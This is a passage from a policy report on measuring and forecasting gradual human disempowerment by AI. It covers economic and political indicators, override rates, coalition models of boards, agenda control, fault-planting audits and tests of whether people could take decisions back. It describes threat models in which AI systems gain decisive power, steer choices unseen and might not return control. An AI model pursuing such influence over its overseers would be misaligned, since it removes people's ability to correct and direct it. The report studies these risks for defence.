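Two other economic indicators concern control: the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount of money it spends without supervision. For culture, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much widely consumed content comes from AI. Counting all content instead could greatly exaggerate AI's influence, for example if AI made 90 of every 100 new songs but people spent 95 per cent of their listening time on songs by humans.

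For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policymaking, security forces and lobbying, and whether voting and other democratic methods still affect what governments do. The complexity of new laws could be a rough guide to whether people can understand them.

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures do not separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. For example, programmers who let AI write all their code may be able to build things they never could before. The post recommends interviewing users and testing whether they can predict what a system will do, since people who can't predict its effects could use it to change a great deal but would have little control over what they changed.

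### What existing economic indicators show

In their research agenda, Brynjolfsson and colleagues list seven groups of indicators: the resources that go into AI, its capabilities, production and jobs, financial markets, changes among industries, the distribution of income, and gaps between countries. Most of these would measure economic change rather than a loss of human influence. Market concentration and the labour share come closest to measuring that loss. Financial markets may give the earliest warning, since interest rates can rise as soon as investors expect faster growth.

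The Stanford Digital Economy Lab began publishing some of these figures regularly in June 2026. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) combines the lab's payroll data with surveys of AI use and a "Transformation Tracker", which follows 12 American data series for signs of explosive growth. The lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) explains that the tracker simulates how each series would vary if it had stayed around its 2010 level. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations counts as mild evidence of transformation, and one at or above the 95th percentile counts as strong evidence. In July 2026, six series showed no evidence, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence, which the lab did not consider decisive.

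Chance alone would put, on average, about two of the 12 series in the mild category and fewer than one in the strong category, so the economy has probably changed since 2010. But AI may not be the cause. The two series with strong evidence are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. Both continue trends that began long before today's AI, and the lab's rule deliberately counts persistent trends as evidence. The 12 series also do not measure who makes decisions.

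Even the history of the labour share is uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable at around 60 per cent for over a century, while Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, say it has fallen significantly since the 1950s. Estimates can differ because statisticians define the share differently, for example in how they divide a self-employed plumber's income between labour and capital. An assessor should therefore settle on a definition before looking for an effect of AI.

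### How prosperity could hide a loss of influence

GDP mostly counts what people pay for, so it misses much of the value of free services. Coyle and Poquiz cite figures from May 2025, when OpenAI had about 400 million weekly users but only 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service. The other 96 per cent received a useful service that hardly appears in measured household consumption. GDP can also miss improvements in quality. If AI helps a hospital diagnose patients more accurately at the same cost, statisticians who value the hospital's output by its costs will record no improvement.

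Greater efficiency can reduce GDP. Suppose a town's residents make 100 visits to a clinic at €50 each, and a free AI service then replaces 40 of those visits with equally good care. Measured output falls from €5,000 to €3,000, although nobody is worse off. Suppose a data centre then opens in the town and adds €10,000 of output by doing calculations for other AI systems, for purposes that no resident chose. Measured output rises to €13,000, but the residents direct a much smaller share of it.

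This would be relative disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and apparent prosperity could mask it. The residents might have better services and lower taxes than before, which would give them little reason to ask who was making the decisions.

Coyle and Poquiz compare the problem to measuring the Industrial Revolution. Tables of what each industry bought and sold would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the rise of the factory. Measuring that would have required counting factories and urban textile workers. Measuring influence similarly requires counting decisions and recording who made them. Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, stresses the need for statistics by business function, which could help by separating AI's use in hiring, for example, from its use in purchasing.

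### Three indicators put through the same checks

The table applies four checks to three of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose. The alarming readings are examples, and a government would need baseline data before choosing its own thresholds.

| Check | Unsupervised AI spending | Major corporate decisions | AI's role in making law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Share of business spending that AI commits without a person approving the purchase | Share of decisions above a fixed size, such as closing a site, in which AI chose the option the firm adopted | Share of new clauses that AI drafted, and how well legislators understand them |
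| Who holds the data | Banks, firms and providers of AI agents | Boards and senior managers | Drafting offices, legislators' staff, lobbyists and AI companies |
| How people could game it | Approve thousands of payments with one click | Have an executive sign whatever AI proposes | Lightly edit AI's text and call it their own |
| Alarming reading | The share doubles in a year while people stop almost no payments | Executives miss most of the faults that an auditor plants in AI's plans | Legislators understand AI-drafted laws much less well than older ones |

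Researchers could test how well legislators understand a law they passed by describing ten situations and asking them how the law would apply to each. Legislators may also understand older laws poorly, so comparing their scores on newer and older laws is more informative than either score alone.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide and how many kinds of decision AI can make. A fall in the override rate can mean that the AI has improved or that reviewers are missing more of its mistakes. Suppose reviewers used to reject 10 per cent of an AI's proposals and now reject 2 per cent. If the share of bad proposals has also fallen from 10 to 2 per cent, the reviewers may still be checking carefully. If 10 per cent of proposals are still bad, the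 reviewers are missing at least four in five of the bad ones.

Planting faults, as in the audits of firms described earlier, would distinguish these cases. But a comment on the forum post notes that oversight can also fail because of an organisation's incentives. A reviewer may notice a fault but stay silent for fear of liability, or managers may respond too slowly. So auditors should also record what happens after someone objects.

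*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes studying group decisions through "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end this power. The three proposed metrics are how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them.

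On a board of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten minimal coalitions. If AI systems hold two seats, only one of the ten consists entirely of people. If they hold a third seat, none does. That third seat lowers the human share only from 60 to 40 per cent, but people can no longer outvote the AI systems, which can now decide everything on their own. In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition decides everything.

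AI can also steer a board without a vote by choosing which options the board considers, much as it can reject job applicants before a manager sees them. Boudreaux calls this agenda control and considers it the most subtle way for people to lose agency. An auditor could ask independent experts to list options before they see the AI's list, then count the good options the AI left out.

### Why a single index would mislead

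Some researchers want to combine such measures into one figure. In August 2025, David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin about plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Another co-author, Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was trying to create it with several other people. They do not appear to have published it. The three indexes that Metaculus listed in July 2026 were on the spread of AI, readiness for AGI in 2030 and threats to American democracy. Duvenaud said that turning claims about disempowerment into measurements was very hard, partly because researchers must define what it means for a group to want something.

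Metaculus' *U.S. Democracy Threat Index* shows one way to track human influence over governments. It uses 39 indicators that Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists, selected in areas such as electoral integrity and civil liberties. Forecasters estimate how likely various threats are, and the index rises with their estimates. Astral Codex Ten's *The Metaculus Democracy Threat Index* gives the example of a party keeping an opponent off the ballot in a state election in 2026, which forecasters considered 3.5 per cent likely. This method can give a warning before anything happens, but a rise in the index would not show whether AI was the cause.

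A simpler example shows the problem with using one number for several kinds of influence. Countries A and B start from the same position. Voter influence is the percentage of disputes between the majority and the richest tenth in which the government sides with the majority. The index is the average of all the measures, each scaled to 100 at the start.

| Measure | Both countries at the start | Country A after ten years | Country B after ten years |
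|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| Household consumption as a share of GDP | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Voter influence | 40% | 40% | 30% |
| Index | 100 | 92 | 92 |

The two countries have the same score but different problems. In country B, the economy needs workers as much as before, but the government sides with the majority less often. In country A, voters have kept their influence and households consume as large a share of output as before, but wages pay for less of what they buy. If households spent all their wages and paid no tax, other income would have covered 14 per cent of their consumption at the start and 36 per cent after ten years.

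Whether that is harmful depends on whether the other income comes from people's own shares or from payments that the government can cut. The index does not distinguish between these cases. Country A would also be a good place to test the argument that people lose political influence once nobody needs their labour, because researchers could check whether voter influence fell in later years.

Changing the weights does not solve the problem. If voter influence counted double, country A would score 94 and country B 88, but this ranking would only reflect a judgement that votes matter more than wages. Gondauri and Batiashvili report their indicators separately because a single index could hide such differences. A government should do the same and also publish the sources of household income.

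### Getting data from AI companies and employers

Coyle and Poquiz note that statistical agencies do not currently identify which AI services firms buy. Surveys usually ask only whether a firm uses AI. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI. A firm where one person summarises emails with AI would count the same in this figure as a firm where AI does all the purchasing.

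Technology companies hold much of the most useful data. Coyle and Poquiz propose partnerships for these companies to share anonymised data with national statistical agencies. Stanford's indicators already depend on data from the payroll company ADP and from Anthropic, but both share it voluntarily and could stop. The payroll sample also leaves out new firms, including those built around AI agents, which may delegate the most decisions to AI.

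Several official programmes supply part of what researchers need:

- **New York State** has asked employers since March 2025 whether automation contributed to the mass layoffs they report. The answers depend on employers' honesty, and they concern jobs rather than decisions.
- **British government departments** must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. The records describe how officials use each tool, but not how often they overrule it.
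- **The EU's Digital Services Act** has let approved researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms since October 2025. This could help to measure how much AI-made content people see.
- **The EU's AI Act** requires employers that use AI for hiring to keep the system's logs for at least six months. This rule was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

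The AI Act's logs would come closest to a record of delegated decisions, but employers would keep them, and the law does not provide for public statistics based on them. A law with modest reporting requirements could produce those statistics. For example, large firms could report each quarter how many purchases AI made, what these were worth, how many a person approved individually and how many a person stopped. Statistical offices already handle confidential company accounts, so they could publish totals for each industry without identifying any firm.

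### Setting thresholds before the data arrive

Thresholds for responding to a loss of human influence should refer to a fixed starting year, because a government that compares each year only with the one before can miss a slow decline. If voters lost 3 per cent of their remaining influence every year and the government responded only to annual falls of more than 5 per cent, it would never respond. After 20 years, voters would have lost 46 per cent of their influence. Boudreaux similarly argues that each decision to hand something to AI may make sense, but that millions of them together can leave nobody really deciding.

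The list of things to count should also stay fixed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of the tasks people did in 1800. A threshold such as "AI does 80 per cent of human tasks" therefore means little unless it specifies which year's tasks are being counted.

Thresholds also have to allow for random variation. If a government checks three indicators every month, and each check has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, it will have about two false alarms a year. If it waited for the same indicator to cross its threshold two months in a row, it would have a false alarm only about once in 11 years, assuming errors in successive months were independent. Errors often persist, so false alarms would be more common than that. Waiting also delays the response to a real problem by a month.

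The government should publish the thresholds and the planned responses together, before ministers or companies have an interest in changing them. A lower threshold could trigger an independent investigation, and a higher one could require human approval for certain decisions. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering minimum levels of human participation in democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Institutions could easily meet these minimums on paper by having someone sign every decision, so inspectors would still need to plant faults.

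### Telling whether people could take decisions back

Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to regain control. AI systems that held power would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the necessary skills, and removing AI from many institutions could be too costly and complex. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to check whether they could return decisions to people if they needed to.

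A practice run would test this better than a written plan. Suppose a city's AI decides 10,000 benefit claims a week, work that once took 200 officers. The city has kept 40 of them, and each can decide 50 claims a week. In an unannounced exercise once a year, the officers could decide copies of real claims without AI while the AI continued to decide the originals. Inspectors would check the quality of the officers' decisions and whether the city could switch the system off without its provider's agreement.

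If the officers were as quick as before, they would decide 2,000 claims a week, a fifth of what the city needs. If training more officers takes six months and most claimants could manage for only one month without payment, the city cannot reverse the delegation in time, even if it has the legal right to. Comparing these two periods is more useful than counting the decisions AI makes. A city that delegates every claim but could replace the AI within a week has kept more control than one that delegates half its claims and has nobody left to train new staff.

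Each organisation may also overestimate its ability to recover if it counts on hiring people from elsewhere. If 50 cities had each kept 40 officers, any one of them could recruit the 160 more it needed from the others. But if a fault in a shared AI model affected all 50 cities at once, they would need 8,000 more officers in total, and there would be none to recruit. A national audit should therefore test whether organisations that rely on the same AI could all go back to making decisions without it at the same time.

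## Projecting effects that have no precedent

Indicators can reveal a loss of influence only after it has begun, and a government may need years to train staff, change tax law or negotiate with other states. It therefore has to plan for AI systems that do not exist yet. Mathematical growth models can work out what a set of assumptions implies, and five other methods can help with what such models leave out:

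| Method | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Finding policies that work in very different futures | A detailed story can seem more likely than it is |
| Expert forecasts | Estimating how likely an outcome is and how much experts disagree | Nobody can check a forecast for 2050 until then |
| Simulations with AI agents | Exploring how many people or firms might interact | Agents may not behave as people would in a new situation |
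| Models trained on old text | Testing whether a forecasting method would have worked in the past | Later facts can leak into the training text |
| Failure analysis | Finding which steps must occur before a harm becomes permanent | It gives no probability on its own |

### Building a set of scenarios

Scenarios are most useful as a set if they differ in the factors that matter most. For economic harm, these include the speed of automation, who owns the machines and how governments respond. Combining two versions of each of these factors gives eight scenarios.

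Suppose an economy produces 100 today and pays 60 in wages, all of it to the majority of people, who also own a tenth of the capital, so their income is 64. Slow automation raises output to 150, half of it paid in wages. Fast automation raises output to 300, but only a tenth goes to wages. In either case, the majority own either a tenth or half of the capital, and the government either does nothing or takes a third of the minority's capital income and gives it to the majority.

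| Automation and ownership | Majority's income without redistribution | Majority's income with redistribution |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, concentrated | 83 | 105 |
| Slow, broad | 113 | 125 |
| Fast, concentrated | 57 | 138 |
| Fast, broad | 165 | 210 |

Faster automation makes the majority poorer if ownership is concentrated and the government does nothing, but richer in the other three combinations of ownership and policy. A study that varied only the speed would not show this. Broad ownership raises the majority's income whether automation is fast or slow, so a government could pursue it without first predicting the speed.

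Each scenario should also state whether a later government could stop people's income, and which early signs would show that the scenario was occurring.

Adding detail makes a scenario easier to imagine but less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has only a 33 per cent chance of happening.

### An example: policy myopia

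Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how governments could lose control by around 2049 because they respond to visible crises and neglect slower dangers. The causal chain has five main steps:

1. AI systems that select information for officials favour whatever attracts the most attention.
2. Officials move money and experts from preventing problems to responding to crises.
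3. Human deliberation starts to look slow and expensive, so officials delegate more decisions to AI.
4. Staff lose the expertise they would need to challenge those decisions.
5. AI systems keep following outdated values, and nobody is able to change them. People still vote, but their votes have little effect.

Sahoo models the loss of expertise with this equation:

next year's capacity = this year's capacity × (1 − δD − α)

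Capacity is people's ability to challenge and change AI's decisions, and D is the share of decisions that AI makes. Delegation reduces capacity by δ (delta), 8 per cent a year. Capacity falls by another 9 per cent, α (alpha), in years when staff do not use their skills. If AI made every decision (D = 1) and staff never used their skills, capacity would fall by 17 per cent a year, to about 6 per cent of its starting level after 15 years.

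The term in brackets can never be greater than 1, so capacity in the model can never rise and any loss is permanent. When Sahoo varied the rate of decline, governments in the model passed the point of no return after 40 to 50 years at the lowest rates and after 8 to 12 years at the highest. These tests do not show what would happen if governments hired and trained new staff.

Suppose training restored a fixed fraction, r, of the missing capacity each year. Even with full delegation and no practice, capacity would settle at r/(r + 0.17) of its original level. That is 23 per cent if r is 5 per cent, and 50 per cent if r is 17 per cent. Whether people lose control would depend largely on how fast they can retrain, and governments could measure that rate.

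Sahoo's historical evidence, a decline in American federal spending on prevention, is also weak. By Sahoo's classification, this spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. The percentages cannot be right, because the federal government spends trillions of dollars a year. They are probably shares of the roughly $175 billion that Sahoo classified as either prevention or crisis response. Most of the decline would also have come before governments used much AI, so it cannot show that AI causes officials to neglect prevention.

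The first two steps would be easy to test. Researchers could give AI-written briefings to a group of officials, with the briefings ranked by public attention for a randomly chosen half of the group and by expected harm for the other half. They could then ask each official to divide a budget between prevention and crisis response.

### What economists and other forecasters expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of very accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, respondents forecast the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, by 2030 AI does most cognitive and physical tasks better than people and costs no more than they do. Respondents could still assume that regulation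 or social norms would delay its use.

The table shows median forecasts for 2050. The ranges in brackets run from the median respondent's 10th percentile to the median respondent's 90th.

| Outcome | Starting level | Economists, overall | Economists, if progress is rapid | AI experts, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
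| Adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |

Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. Even in that scenario, no group's median growth forecast came close to the 30 per cent that some researchers discuss. The main reason economists gave was that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

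There is wide uncertainty around the medians. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario, the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 ranged from about 45 to 65 per cent. The pooled forecasts gave roughly a one in seven chance that it would be below 45 per cent, which would mean tens of millions of people had left the workforce.

Tom Cunningham has argued that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. But Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement about long-run outcomes was about what very capable AI would do to the economy. If they are right, experts could continue to disagree about jobs and growth after they agree on what AI can do.

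These forecasts are informed opinions with no record of accuracy. Only about 3 per cent of the experts invited completed the survey, and the prizes rewarded well-explained answers rather than correct ones. AI has also advanced quickly since the survey closed.

Someone who thinks rapid progress is more likely than the economists did can still use their conditional forecasts by changing the weights. The economists expected a labour share in 2050 of 52 per cent with slow progress, 50 with moderate and 45 with rapid. Weighting these by their average probabilities gives 0.386 × 52 + 0.474 × 50 + 0.140 × 45 = 50 per cent, the same as their overall forecast. If rapid progress had a 50 per cent chance and the other two scenarios kept their relative odds, the result would be 48 per cent. These results are approximate because this weighting is exact only for averages, and the forecasts are medians.

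### Conditional questions and scoring

Researchers can score a conditional forecast only if its condition is met. If AI progress turns out to be moderate, they will never know whether the forecasts of what would happen under rapid progress were good.

Conditional forecasts also do not measure cause and effect. Forecasters might expect higher unemployment if a government pays for retraining, because governments do this when unemployment is rising. It would be better to ask forecasters what would happen if a lottery decided which of several similar regions got the programme.

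A common measure for forecasts on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance expects a score of 0.21 if they forecast 30 per cent, but 0.25 if they forecast 10 per cent.

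A suitable score for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The economists' range for growth under rapid progress is 6 percentage points wide, and the AI experts' is 7. If growth were 4 per cent, the economists would score slightly better, at 6 against 7. If growth were 8 per cent, the economists would miss by 1 point and score 16, while the AI experts would still score 7.

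*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that scoring long-range forecasts can take years. Karger and colleagues describe a partial remedy, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts every month for three years. Frequent short-term questions show who forecasts well over months, but those people may not forecast 2050 better than others.

### AI agents in place of people and firms

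Simulations let researchers test changes they could not impose on real people. They could give each of 1,000 AI agents a role, such as a clerk with €5,000 in savings or the owner of an insurance firm, and let the agents trade, apply for jobs and vote. The researchers could then eliminate half the jobs and see how the agents voted.

In the best-known comparison of AI agents with real people, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each in 2024 and gave each transcript to an agent. The agents predicted the participants' answers to a social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers, for example, the agents would get 68 per cent right. The agents were less accurate at predicting behaviour in economic games, which is closer to what an economic simulation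 has to predict.

Agents that match people's behaviour today may still wrongly predict how people would behave in a society without work. People save, study and vote partly because they expect to have jobs, and the text that AI learns from reflects this. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models represent English-language writing from 1831 to 1930 and found none fully persuasive. Models can at least learn about that period from its books and newspapers, but no one has written from a society in which AI does nearly all the work.

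Using more agents does not solve this problem. If all 1,000 run on one model that overestimates people's willingness to retrain, the simulation will give a precise but wrong answer. The model's training data may also include the results of famous studies, so a simulation could reproduce those results without predicting them. A fairer test would be to publish a simulation's predictions before the results of a trial with real people come out.

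Simulations are more convincing when they represent AI systems rather than people. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests studying how ideas spread among AI agents and how well groups of agents can escape harmful but stable arrangements. Researchers can observe AI systems directly in these experiments, although later models may behave differently.

### Testing predictions with models from the past

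In his interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud described a way to test long-range forecasts without waiting decades. Researchers would train a model only on text from before a certain date, such as 1950, and compare its predictions with what happened next. If this worked, similar methods might help governments compare the long-run effects of policies today.

Duvenaud has since helped to build such a model. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained it on English text published before 1931. They then used the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events to measure how surprising each description was. Events after 1930 were more surprising than earlier ones, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which surprise levelled off.

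This is weak evidence about foresight, because a model trained on text up to 1930 would assign low probability to the names and terms in a description of a moon landing even if it predicted space travel. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* also objects that the announcement gives researchers too little evidence to reproduce the experiment.

Later facts can also leak into the training data through misdated documents or new introductions to old books. Talkie, for example, has learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks with 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. If a model recalls events after its cutoff date, its training data included later text. The model must also recall earlier events, because a model that had learned no history would show no leaks either.

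*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 470 forecasting questions and found that the much easier approach of telling a modern model to ignore everything it knows after a certain date does not work. Using only events after the model's stated training cutoff is safer, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the true cutoff may be a few months later than the stated one. Researchers should therefore use events after the model's release, which leaves too short a period to test forecasts over decades.

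In a test closer to this report's subject, researchers could ask a model trained only on text up to 1930 what share of Americans would work on farms in 1970, or how many telephone operators there would be once callers could dial for themselves. They should compare its answers with a simple extrapolation of pre-1930 trends. If the model were no more accurate than the extrapolation, they would have little reason to trust the method.

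If talkie failed, the cause might be its limited ability rather than the method, since it is much weaker than current models. If it succeeded, that would not show that the method can predict an economy that hardly needs human workers, because displaced farm workers and operators in the period tested could find other jobs.

### Low agency and a low chance of keeping it

Failure analysis starts from a harmful outcome and asks what would have to go wrong to produce it. For permanent disempowerment, Sienicki and Sienicki define two quantities. H is how much influence people have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Q is the probability that, once a particular harmful process has begun, people will keep or regain their influence rather than lose it permanently.

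A city that uses AI could be in any of four situations:

| | High Q | Low Q |
|---|---|---|
| High H | Officials make most decisions and train their successors | Officials make most decisions, but the city has stopped training anyone to replace them |
| Low H | AI runs the city for a year after a flood, and officials practise taking over again | AI runs the city, and nobody else knows how |

An assessor who counted only AI's decisions would therefore misjudge both the flooded city and the city that has stopped training staff. A low H or a low Q does not prove that people have permanently lost their influence.

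Sienicki and Sienicki also separate harms that follow a catastrophe from those that do not. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and a 90 per cent chance that humanity would then avoid extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The risk of reaching one of those outcomes through a catastrophe is 1 per cent. If there is also a 3 per cent chance of permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe, the total risk is 4 per cent. An assessor who considered only catastrophes would miss three quarters of it.

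### Small studies that are feasible now

Not all useful research needs a large budget. In May 2025, Douglas published a list of research projects on gradual disempowerment. He expects that on many of them, a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress in 10 to 20 hours. The table gives examples of small studies that would fit his topics:

| Topic on Douglas's list | Possible small study |
|---|---|
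| The fall of the British aristocracy | Compare landowners' share of cabinet posts with their share of national wealth, decade by decade |
| The stability of property rights | Collect 20 cases in which a state seized a rich group's property, and record whether the economy still needed that group |
| Counterarguments | Write the best case that people could keep their influence by investing in AI, and list every assumption it requires |
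| Groups of AI agents | Give 100 agents a harmful rule that they would all benefit from dropping together, and see whether they drop it |
| Interactions between risks | List how putting all advanced AI development in one national laboratory would affect each risk |

Douglas guesses that a single laboratory would reduce competitive pressure but might make a coup easier. Studying one risk at a time would miss this trade-off.

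### Choosing between two studies

A study can improve a decision only if some possible result would change that decision. Suppose a government plans to let AI decide benefit claims in every city and could keep trained officers in reserve for €300 million. It believes there is a 10 per cent chance that cities could not take the work back without these officers, and that this failure would cost €2 billion. The expected loss is €200 million, so the government would not pay for the reserve.

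It could first commission either an unannounced practice run in 20 cities or a cheaper simulation with AI agents:

| | Practice run | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | €5 million | €0.5 million |
| Chance of a warning if the problem is real | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of a warning if it is not | 10% | 40% |
| Overall chance of a warning | 17% | 42% |
| Chance that the problem is real after a warning | 47% | 14% |
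| Expected loss without the reserve after a warning | €941 million | €286 million |
| Decision after a warning | Pay for the reserve | Still do not pay |
| Value of the study before its cost | €109 million | Nothing |

A warning from the practice run would save the government an average of €641 million (€941 million − €300 million). The chance of a warning is 17 per cent, so the practice run would save an average of €109 million, or €104 million after the cost of the study. The simulation would cost a tenth as much, but it would be a waste of money because the government would do the same thing whatever the result.

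The ranking depends on these estimates, so the government should vary them. If the reserve cost €250 million, a warning from the simulation would barely justify paying for the reserve. The simulation would then be worth about €15 million before subtracting its cost, but the practice run about €118 million.

The size of the possible harm also affects which result of the practice run could change the government's decision. If the government counted the public's loss of control as well as the financial cost, and so valued the harm at €4 billion, the expected loss would be €400 million and the government would pay for the reserve without any study. The practice run would still be worth about €169 million before subtracting its cost, because there is an 83 per cent chance that it would give no warning, and the government could then safely save most of the money.
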